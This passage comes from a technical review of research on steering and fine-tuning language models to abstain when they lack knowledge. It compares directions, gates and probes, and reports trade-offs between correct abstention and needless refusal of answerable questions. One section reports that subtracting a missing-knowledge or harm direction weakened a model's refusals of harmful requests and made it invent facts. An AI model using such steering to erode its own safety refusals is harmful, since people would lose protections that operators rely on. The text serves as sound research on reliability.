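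The features also suggest that models differ in their default behavior. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer unless a name seems familiar. Qwen3 1.7B appears to answer by default, and Kazei found features that mark a refusal but none that similarly marks a wrong answer. Kazei searched only one dictionary, which captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states, so the dictionary may have missed such a feature.

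### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

If abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety share a mechanism, steering one could change the other. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3 4B, a small model that can reason before it answers.

They computed each direction from 64 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair share a template and differ in one or two phrases. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. A question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* becomes unanswerable when a fictional title replaces the real one. Instructions for picking a lock become instructions for planning a week's meals.

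Sharing a template matters because a difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Suppose missing knowledge moves the hidden state by 3 units along one axis, and a difference in topic moves it by 4 along a perpendicular axis. The direction is then (3, 4), with length 5, so a push of strength 16 moves the state only 9.6 units along the missing-knowledge axis. If the paired questions share a topic, the topic difference disappears and the push moves the state the full 16 units along that axis. Kazei saw signs of the same problem, since the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers partly reflected the questions' topics and dates.

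As this reasoning predicts, directions derived from template pairs steered the model more strongly than directions derived from unmatched questions in separate datasets, for all three reasons to abstain. Some of this advantage may come from the test, because Itai and colleagues measured both kinds of direction on 128 further template pairs for each reason, which resemble the original template pairs but not the unmatched questions.

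The researchers steered one layer at a time and found the strongest effects in the middle of the network. Of the 36 layers, the most effective were 20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for harm. The model's output stayed mostly intact at strength 16, but at 32 more than 10% of replies broke down in some settings, for example into repeated tokens. The right strength depends on the model. Before scaling, the difference between the two averages was roughly ten times as long in Qwen3 4B as in Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers steered Llama much less strongly. Random directions had no clear effect at any of the strengths they tried on Qwen.

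Adding a direction in some middle layers made Qwen3 4B abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional things. The model already refused every harmful request before steering. But each direction also made it abstain more on the matching answerable prompts, so better prompt pairs strengthened the effect without making it selective. Itai and colleagues cite 2026 work by Joad and colleagues that found much the same for other kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing more and refusing needlessly.

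Adding or subtracting a direction in the middle layers also changed the model's written reasoning. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model first answered 1940. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, it reasoned that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which one the user meant. Asked about the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the model first said that no such team was known. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, it gave a date for the team's last no-hitter. These are single examples, and the study measured only whether the model abstained, not whether its other answers were right.

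Steering along a direction meant for one kind of prompt also changed the model's answers to other kinds. Before steering, the model said that it didn't recall a film character called Susie Trenton. Subtracting the harm direction made it name an actress who doesn't exist. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made it name an author for the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country. The ambiguity direction hardly affected refusals of harmful requests, though. Each of the other two directions affected both kinds of prompt besides its own.

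The overlap between the directions is small but larger than chance. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the most effective layers, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. With a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 along one direction moves the state by about 3 along the other.

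In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap between the directions for missing knowledge and harm. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of a character in a novel, of a neighbour, of the Library of Congress and of the user's building management. The first request has no answer, answering the second would violate someone's privacy, and the other two are controls that a model can answer. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions of them with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

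Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls, so both directions include whatever changes when a model is about to refuse. Itai and colleagues did not select pairs by how the model behaved. Son and colleagues also report the layer where the two directions agree most, while the 0.19 is for directions from two different layers, each chosen for its steering effect. And in the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution. If that happens often, the directions will share that change of subject as well as the change from answering to refusing.

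Both studies found that the mechanisms overlap but are not the same. Son and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from their controls. A probe trained on harmful prompts was 80% to 86% accurate on missing-knowledge prompts, while one trained on missing-knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful ones, where chance is 50%. They suggest that the model first determines that it will refuse, then determines the reason in its last layers. In the final layer of their retrained Llama, the shared direction favours words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

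Their steering results fit this account but test less of it, because they only added directions to prompts the models would normally answer and never subtracted them from prompts the models refused. Refusals rose strongly in the retrained Llama and only a little in the retrained Gemma. In one example, adding only the part specific to missing knowledge led the model to say it refused because of what it didn't know, while adding only the part specific to harm led it to cite safety.

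Subtracting an "I don't know" vector is riskier in practice than adding one. An operator might subtract it because a model declines too many questions it could answer. On Qwen3 4B, subtracting the missing-knowledge direction also weakened refusals of harmful requests, so anyone who does this should test those refusals too.

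## Steering only when the model seems not to know

A constant vector pushes every question equally hard, so it does little to help a model choose which ones to answer. Conditional steering scales the push with a gate:

**h**′ = **h** + g(x)**v**.

Here **v** is a vector that steers the model toward abstaining, and g(x) is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that grows with the model's internal signal that it can't answer question x.

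In the earlier toy example, an unanswerable question scored 1.5 along the steering direction and an answerable one 0.5, and adding 2 to both left the gap at 1. If the gate multiplies that 2 by 0.9 for the unanswerable question and by 0.1 for the answerable one, the scores become 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3 and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the gap grows to 2.6. The answerable question's score hardly changes, so the model should answer it as before.

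The benefit depends on the gate's accuracy. If the gate mistakenly gives an answerable question a score of 0.9, the model still gets almost the full steering. An operator who trusts the gate could instead use it to block answers outright, without steering. Steering may still be better than blocking, because a model with a firm answer can give it despite a false alarm. A steered model also writes its own reply, so it can explain what is missing.

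### What the gate adds to the push

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers put 4,000 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer and five random samples. If none of the six answers was correct, the researchers called a wrong main answer an uncertain error when at most two samples repeated it and a confident error when at least four did.

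Their steering vector points from the mean activation on questions with a correct answer among the six to the mean activation on questions with none. The gate steers at full strength if a probe's score at the end of the prompt is higher than the scores of 90% of correctly answered questions, and otherwise does nothing. For comparison, they built a similar gate that uses the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token instead of a probe.

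The table shows the increase in the models' abstention rate after steering, in percentage points. "Weaker push" is a constant push that loses as many correct answers as the probe gate does.

| | Llama: uncertain errors | Llama: correct answers | Qwen: uncertain errors | Qwen: correct answers | Gemma: uncertain errors | Gemma: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full push on every question | 44.4 | 7.5 | 30.1 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 0.8 |
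| Weaker push on every question | 24.9 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Probe gate | 28.9 | 2.5 | 25.2 | 0.8 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| Entropy gate | 40.0 | 3.4 | 22.8 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 0.6 |

When both lose the same number of correct answers, the probe gate catches more uncertain errors than a constant push in all three models, but the difference is large only in Qwen. Even there, each loses 4 correct answers out of 472, so one or two questions could change the comparison. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80% of the full push's gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers. The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate only in Llama. Gating helps, but these results give little reason to prefer hidden states to token probabilities as the trigger.

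These results also allow a rough comparison between steering the model toward abstention and blocking every answer the entropy gate flags. The gate is designed to flag about 10% of correct answers, and on Llama it also flagged 78% of uncertain errors and 22% of confident ones. Blocking would have withheld all of these answers. Steering turned only 3.4% of correct answers into abstentions, but it caught only 40% of uncertain errors. Blocking with a stricter threshold might do equally well, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't test this.

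Steering mostly fails to turn confident errors into abstentions. Even at full strength on every question, it made the models abstain on only 2% to 5% more of these errors. Uncertain answers are easier to turn into abstentions. Steering in a random direction also worked on some of them, but on far fewer when the side effect on unrelated text was the same.

### A gate built from sparse features

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on-off switch with a graded gate. Its experiments use multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" among the options, mainly on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images.

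To find suitable features, the researchers took 5,000 answerable questions and made four unanswerable versions of each by swapping the image, asking about an object that wasn't in the picture, adding a false assumption, or removing the right option. They kept only the answerable questions the model got right and the unanswerable versions for which it already chose "Unanswerable".

For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, the researchers subtracted its average activity on the answered questions from its average on the abstentions. The three features with the largest positive differences became abstention features, and the three with the largest negative differences became commitment features. The steering vector adds the abstention directions **a** and subtracts the commitment directions **c**, each scaled to length 1:

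**v** = α(**a**₁ + **a**₂ + **a**₃ − **c**₁ − **c**₂ − **c**₃).

The gate depends on u(x), the average activity of the three abstention features at the last token of the prompt:

g(x) = σ((u(x) − τ) / T).

The threshold τ is halfway between the average u for abstentions and the average u for answers, and T is a quarter of the distance between them. A question with the average u for abstentions therefore gets σ(2), or 0.88, of the full push, and one with the average u for answers gets σ(−2), or 0.12. The strongest single feature averaged 19.9 on abstentions and 4.5 on answers. If the gate used only that feature, τ would be 12.2 and T about 3.8, and a question with an activity of 16 would get 0.73 of the full push.

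The method adds g(x)**v** to the hidden states of all prompt tokens, including image tokens, at one layer. It does not steer the reply tokens. Steering the prompt can still change which option the model picks, because the reply starts from the steered state of the last prompt token. The procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

Hasanov and colleagues tested the method on UNK-VQA, a dataset of questions about images in which some questions have been altered so that the image no longer contains the answer. They combined the accuracy on answerable questions (a) and on unanswerable ones (b) into the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low.

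| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt urging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Asking the model if its answer is correct | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without the dictionary | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Dr. No has the highest harmonic mean, but it also reduces accuracy on answerable questions. On 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, it gains 17 correct abstentions and loses 6 right answers, about one in six of those the model would have given without it.

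Dr. No's lead over simpler methods is also small. The 95% confidence interval for its harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions runs from 38.0 to 39.5, which includes the result for steering with ordinary hidden states. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of the "Unanswerable" option reached 38.0 at one setting, but only 36.3 at the setting chosen on validation questions. The wording of the option may matter as much as steering. When the option read "The image does not provide enough information", the unsteered model got 32.9% of answerable and 46.1% of unanswerable questions right, a harmonic mean of 38.4. The paper gives this mean as 34.8 and reports that Dr. No improved it, but the accuracies it lists imply that Dr. No lowered it from 38.4 to 36.4.

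Randomly chosen features brought the harmonic mean to only 35.6, so the choice of features matters. The value of the gate is less certain, because Hasanov and colleagues selected it on validation questions but didn't report how the same features perform without it.

### When the options are the problem

MM-UPD, another set of image questions, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. The unsolvable version may lack the right option, have options that don't fit the question, or have a question that doesn't match the image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

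| Pairs handled correctly | Right option missing | Options don't fit | Image doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Threshold on token log-probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Threshold on token entropy | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Prompt urging abstention | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Dr. No with that prompt | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

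On its own, Dr. No does best only when the question doesn't fit the image. Combined with the prompt, it also does best when the options don't fit. Over all three kinds, the combination averages 49.2% and the log-probability threshold averages 48.1%, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Dr. No does worst when the right option is missing. The question and the image still make sense together, so the model has to notice that none of the options matches its answer. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that their features mainly detect a mismatch between parts of the input. Their training examples included questions with the right option removed, but they kept only those on which the model already abstained, which may have left few examples of the kind it tends to miss.

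### From synthetic maths to other text questions

The same method works on text. Hasanov and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5 2B, taking features from SUM, a set of synthetic maths problems in solvable and unsolvable versions. They then tested it on parts of AbstentionBench without choosing new features.

Across three sets of maths problems, average accuracy on unanswerable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 71.1 to 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best confidence threshold. The paper describes Dr. No as best on all three sets, but in its own results semantic entropy scores higher on one, UMWP (78.4 against 77.1).

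This is transfer from one source of maths problems to another. On MuSiQue, where a question requires combining facts from several passages, the harmonic mean fell from 61.1 to 59.9. The researchers suggest this is because the gate reads the hidden state before the model has written anything, but a missing fact may become apparent only once the model tries to combine the passages.

### Stepping in while a model reasons

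A system can instead monitor the model's hidden states as it works through a problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests this on five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were already prompted to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. A distilled Llama 8B model invented an answer to 28% of the unanswerable SUM problems and ran out of tokens on 55%. In more than half of the cases where a model ran out of tokens, it would say "I don't know" if the researchers interrupted it at some point and asked for its answer.

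*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses a linear probe as the detector. The probe takes the output of one layer's attention step as input, and the researchers trained it on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. At the end of each stretch of reasoning, often marked by the word "wait", the system averages the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. With the full reasoning available, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP.

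The intervention is a text instruction instead of a vector. If the average prediction crosses the gate's threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, the system tells the model that the problem may lack information, not to make assumptions, and to answer "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing. The system also cuts the reasoning short.

| | SUM: abstains on unanswerable | SUM: right on answerable | UMWP: abstains on unanswerable | UMWP: right on answerable |
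|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

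These are large gains with only small losses. The biggest loss, 2.5 points, is about seven of the 284 answerable problems in the SUM test. The models also tended to abstain for the right reason. The distilled Llama model correctly explained what was wrong with 53% of the unanswerable SUM problems, up from 14%, and used about half as many tokens on them as before.

The instruction and the early stop both contribute. Without the instruction, the distilled Llama model abstained on only 26% of the unanswerable SUM problems and invented more answers than with no intervention. Without the early stop, it abstained on 43%.

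To see whether the hidden states were needed, the researchers also triggered the intervention whenever an interrupted model gave "I don't know" as its current answer. On SUM, every model abstained less often with this trigger than with the probe. The distilled Qwen 7B, for example, abstained 42% of the time instead of 74%. On UMWP, Qwen3 8B abstained more often with this trigger than with the probe (91% against 87%), but its accuracy on answerable problems was lower (90.0% against 93.7%).

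The study didn't test giving the firm instruction on every problem, so it can't show how many right answers using the probe preserves. When Wagner's checking prompt was applied to every forum question, it made Llama challenge more than half of the sound ones. The firm instruction might cause similar errors on complete maths problems, or these models might mostly ignore it there.

### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

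Steering can also make a model hedge. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the uncertainty that a reply expresses from the uncertainty that shows up when the model answers the same question repeatedly. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" give the same answer, but the second expresses more doubt.

A larger model rated the doubt in each reply. The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction between questions that got doubtful replies and questions that got confident ones. When a detector predicts a wrong answer, the system adds this direction with strength

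α(x) = s(x) − d(x), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum.

Here s(x) is the semantic entropy of repeated answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and d(x) is the doubt already expressed in the reply. If s is 0.8 and the model gives a confident answer with d = 0.1, the steering strength is 0.7. If the reply hedges more, with d = 0.6, the strength is 0.2. If d is higher than s, the strength is 0.

The averages over three sets of factual questions are:

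| | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | of which confident | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 35.4% | 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 43.1% | 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 27.0% | 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

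Ji and colleagues report that confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, but only part of that drop came from abstention. On Llama 8B, the share of confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points, 6.7 because the model gave fewer wrong answers and 3.4 because it hedged wrong answers it still gave. Steering still removed more wrong answers than right ones, by about three to one on Llama 8B and about six to one on Mistral and Qwen.

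To avoid the extra computation of sampling, the researchers also predicted both kinds of uncertainty with probes at the end of the question. They call the results somewhat worse but comparable. On Llama 8B, however, the rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to only 22.3% with probes, compared with 19.0% with sampling. On PopQA, it fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with probes and 21.6% with sampling.

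A control with random vectors suggests that the timing of steering matters a great deal. When sampling determined when and how strongly to steer, a random direction reduced confident wrong answers to 20.1% on TriviaQA and 28.8% on PopQA, slightly lower than the proper direction achieved when probes determined this. On Natural Questions, the proper direction with probes did better, at 28.5% against 35.2% for the random direction with sampling.

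### Steering toward a correct answer

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), a method for correcting a model's wrong answers. It optimises the steering direction and calibrates when and how strongly to steer. "Abstention" here means withholding the intervention. If MERA can't find a correction with enough confidence, it leaves the hidden states alone, and the user gets the model's original answer, right or wrong. Sadeghi and Becker list MERA among the methods that gate the intervention.

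They describe it as steering along a probe's own direction, with a strength that a formula sets for each token. The geometry of a linear probe shows how such a formula can work. Suppose the probe gives a hidden state the error score s = **w** · **h** + b, and the system wants to lower the score to a target t. The smallest push that does so is

−((s − t) / ‖**w**‖²)**w** if s > t, and zero otherwise.

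With **w** = (1.5, 0.5), s = 1.5 and t = 0, the push is −0.6**w**, or (−0.9, −0.3), which lowers the score by exactly 1.5. A state with a score of 0.2 gets a much smaller push, and one with a negative score gets none. So t determines both when the system steers and how far.

Hedström and colleagues report that MERA corrected more errors than existing steering methods across several datasets and model families, without making performance worse. They also found that adding MERA to other steering methods could improve them.

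A lower error score doesn't guarantee a better answer, though, because a direction that detects a property well can be poor for changing it. Suppose the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers differ by 3 units on one axis, where the variance is 1, and by 4 on another, where the variance is 16. A good detector divides each difference by its variance to discount the noisy axis, which gives the direction (3, 0.25). The difference in means is (3, 4). If the model's behaviour depends on both axes, a push along the detector's direction leaves out most of the difference on the second axis.

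Sadeghi and Becker found such a split in all three of their models. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference in means, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For missing knowledge, the two directions were closer, and the probe direction produced 73% to 100% as many extra abstentions on uncertain errors as the difference in means.

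In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect one type of failure with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected it. The same probe was somewhat useful for choosing which answers to withhold, with an AUROC of 0.61, better than five other uncertainty measures. All 29 configurations used fixed pushes, so a method like MERA, which adapts the push to each hidden state, might still work.

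## Fine-tuning the model on its own internal signals

With fine-tuning, the developer uses the model's internal uncertainty signals only once, to prepare training examples. Afterwards the model abstains by itself, but the operator can no longer adjust a threshold for abstaining.

### Sorting questions by whether the model got them right

Much of this work starts from a method that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *R-Tuning*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess plausible answers when they don't know, because it trains them to give the reference answer to every question, including questions about facts they never learned.

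In R-Tuning, the model answers each training question once, and the researchers sort the questions by whether the answer was right. In the main version, the model then trains on the reference answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A second version replaces the reference answer with a refusal when the model was wrong. The later studies below use the second version and call it R-Tuning. Developers can also use reinforcement learning with a reward for abstention, as in TruthRL. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes both R-Tuning and TruthRL.

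Zhang and colleagues tested models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on subjects left out of the training data. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The gains were largest at 13 billion parameters (77.3 against 64.1 on one set of factual questions), but on the same set the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1). On three sets of unanswerable questions, the tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the time. None of those sets included answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored higher.

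R-Tuning labels a question as known or unknown based on a single answer, which is poor evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the answer to each of 1,000 obscure questions. R-Tuning will label about 300 of them as known and 700 as unknown. Training then teaches the model to answer the first group and refuse the second, although its hidden states may look much the same for both. R-Tuning can also label a question the model knows as unknown, if the marking rejects a right answer because of its format.

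Zhang and colleagues also sampled ten answers per question and labelled the half of the questions with the highest answer entropy "unsure". This beat the one-answer version in 8 of 12 comparisons.

### Keeping only the clear cases

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to find and discard the doubtful examples. Their method, GeoDe (short for geometric denoising), starts by having the model answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. They train a logistic regression probe to predict from the final layer's hidden state whether the answer was right. They then apply the probe to the roughly 77,600 remaining training questions and compute each one's signed distance from the probe's boundary, where right and wrong are equally likely:

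d(**h**) = (**w** · **h** + b) / ‖**w**‖.

The distance is positive if the probe predicts a right answer and negative if it predicts a wrong one. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary in either direction. It trains the model on the reference answer when the distance is positive and on "I don't know" when it is negative.

The paper's formula takes the absolute value of the numerator, which can't be right for this last step. Every distance would be zero or positive, and the model would never train on "I don't know". The absolute value belongs only in ranking questions by their distance from the boundary.

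For the toy probe from earlier, with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the hidden states (2, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have signed distances from the boundary of 0.95, −0.32 and −1.90. If GeoDe could keep two of the three, it would drop (0, 1), which is closest to the boundary, and train the model to answer the first question and refuse the third. Dividing by ‖**w**‖ doesn't affect the ranking, because ‖**w**‖ is the same for every question. Keeping the questions farthest from the boundary therefore means keeping those on which the probe is most confident.

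A lucky guess can still skew the probe slightly, but the probe is trained on thousands of questions. If the model's hidden state for the guessed question resembles its hidden states for many questions it got wrong, the probe will probably classify the question as "I don't know."

An and colleagues evaluate the fine-tuned model with three F1 scores. They call a question known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, and unknown if it answered wrongly. The helpfulness score combines the share of known questions that the tuned model answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. It excludes correct answers to unknown questions. The abstention score combines the share of unknown questions that the tuned model refuses with the share of its refusals that are on unknown questions. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

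Suppose a tuned model faces 60 known and 40 unknown questions. It answers 48 of the known ones correctly, answers 2 wrongly and refuses 10. It refuses 30 of the unknown ones and answers 10 wrongly. Its scores are then 80 for helpfulness, 75 for abstention and 77.4 for reliability.

The table gives reliability scores for Llama 3 8B with the probe at the last token of the question. The model trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three sets test transfer. Natural Questions comes from search queries and SciQ from science exams. Plain prompting means telling the untuned model, with examples, to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. Probe-Tuning and GeoDe both label questions with a probe, but only GeoDe discards the doubtful ones.

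| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe-Tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

GeoDe beats R-Tuning on all four datasets, by 2.7 points on TriviaQA and by about 5 on each of the others. On TriviaQA, half of the gain comes from using the probe's labels and half from discarding doubtful questions. On Natural Questions, most of the gain comes from the labels, while on SciQ most comes from discarding questions.

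On Natural Questions, GeoDe scores lower than plain prompting on helpfulness (54.0 against 61.4). Its reliability score is higher only because it scores so much better on abstention (78.4 against 56.3). On TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, GeoDe also scores higher on helpfulness, by 2.2 points. So for users who care mostly about getting answers, fine-tuning on one kind of question can make a model less useful on another.

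The SimpleQA results need to be considered separately because Llama 3 8B answers only 6.8% of its questions correctly. A model that refused every question would have an abstention score of about 96, slightly above GeoDe's 94.8. The difference in reliability between GeoDe and R-Tuning comes from helpfulness, which is low for both, at 18.4 and 14.6 respectively.

The advantage is also smaller on Qwen3 8B. GeoDe leads R-Tuning by 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 2.9 on Natural Questions, but by less than 1 point on SciQ and SimpleQA. On Qwen3 1.7B, GeoDe scores 53.8 on Natural Questions and R-Tuning scores 54.1.

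### Whether the probe is needed

An and colleagues tested the idea of a doubtful zone by training Qwen3 8B on different quarters of the questions, ranked by distance from the boundary. Reliability on TriviaQA was 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter, 74.6 after training on a quarter from the middle, and 73.2 after training on the nearest quarter. The probe's AUROC on the questions nearest the boundary was below 0.6, so its labels there are not much better than chance.

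Sampling answers can also identify clear cases. A stricter version of R-Tuning samples ten answers per question and keeps only questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. On TriviaQA it scored 76.2, roughly halfway between ordinary R-Tuning (75.0) and GeoDe, and above a version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after the answer (75.6). It tied with that version on Natural Questions. Discarding doubtful examples helps, but the probe's main contribution may be identifying them without generating ten answers per question.

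GeoDe's reliability also depends on keeping 25% of the questions. On TriviaQA, it drops to 75.6 if GeoDe keeps half of them and to 68.1, well below ordinary R-Tuning, if it keeps only a sixteenth. Since 25% is the best setting on the same questions that the main comparison uses, GeoDe's lead there may be somewhat inflated.

The mix of training examples has a strong effect too. With 20,000 examples, pairing a larger share of the questions with answers rather than "I don't know" made the tuned models give more right answers and more wrong ones. Changing the mix is much like moving a gate's threshold, except that the developer has to retrain the model. Two methods can therefore differ in how often they abstain simply because their training sets contain different shares of "I don't know".

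In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) sorted the questions without an answer key. They computed the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its own answer, then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer on the rest. They compared this with training on R-Tuning-style labels, using six Llama and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters at approximately matched coverage.

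Fine-tuning with and without correctness labels produced no statistically detectable difference on any model. On Llama 3.1 8B, 44.5% of the untuned model's answers were wrong, compared with 14.9% after fine-tuning with labels and 16.4% without them. But the label-free version answered only 38% of questions on Llama 3.1 8B and 9% on Qwen3 4B, where 9% is about 63 of the 700 test questions. With so few answers, even a sizeable difference could go undetected.

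The loss of right answers is also large. If training didn't change the answers themselves, Llama 3.1 8B kept only about 57% of the right answers it gave before, and withheld about 1.6 wrong answers for every right one. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of about seven to one, presumably at a different threshold.

The label-free method trains the model to repeat its confident errors, because the sorting step classifies them as knowledge. Correctness labels can mark those errors as wrong, but refusal tuning may still work poorly on errors whose hidden states resemble those for known facts.

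### Building a steering vector into one layer

The methods described so far train a model to produce particular words. Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning (CASAL; Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one layer to produce the hidden states that steering would have produced. "Amortized" means that the developer computes the steering once, during training.

CASAL also begins by sampling ten answers per question. It labels a question known if at least seven answers are right, labels it unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discards it otherwise. This rule keeps most lucky guesses from being labeled known. A question that the model guesses correctly 30% of the time has a 30% chance of being labeled known based on one answer, but only about a 1% chance under this rule.

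The researchers then take the hidden states **a**(x) at the last token of each question, at one chosen layer. The steering vector **v** is the difference-in-means direction from known to unknown questions. Each question gets a target:

**t**(x) = **a**(x) + α**v** if x is unknown, and **t**(x) = **a**(x) − α**v** if x is known.

Training adjusts weights in the chosen layer so that its new output **â**(x) comes close to the target. The loss is

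L = (mean of ‖**t**(x) − **â**(x)‖² over unknown questions) + (mean of ‖**t**(x) − **â**(x)‖² over known questions).

CASAL uses no other loss, so it never trains the model on the words "I don't know". It relies on the shifted hidden state to make the later layers produce a refusal.

This differs from a constant push in an important way. The same weights have to move unknown questions in one direction and known questions in the other, so the layer must learn to tell them apart. Suppose that the layer's input suggests a probability p that a question is unknown, and that the two kinds are equally common. The squared error is then smallest when the shift is the average of the two possible shifts:

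pα**v** − (1 − p)α**v** = (2p − 1)α**v**.

A question with p = 0.9 gets 0.8 of the full push toward abstention, one with p = 0.5 gets no push, and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.8 of the full push toward answering. An ideal version of CASAL would therefore build conditional steering, including the gate, into the weights, though a single layer may only approximate this.

The method takes little computation because its loss depends on only one layer and one token. Ordinary fine-tuning must run the whole model to compute the probabilities of the answer's tokens, even if it changes only one layer. Yang and colleagues report that CASAL needs less than a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA training does. With 640 examples, it matched or beat other fine-tuning methods that had 12,800. These figures leave out the ten answers sampled per question to make the labels, but the other methods in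 the comparison used the same labels.

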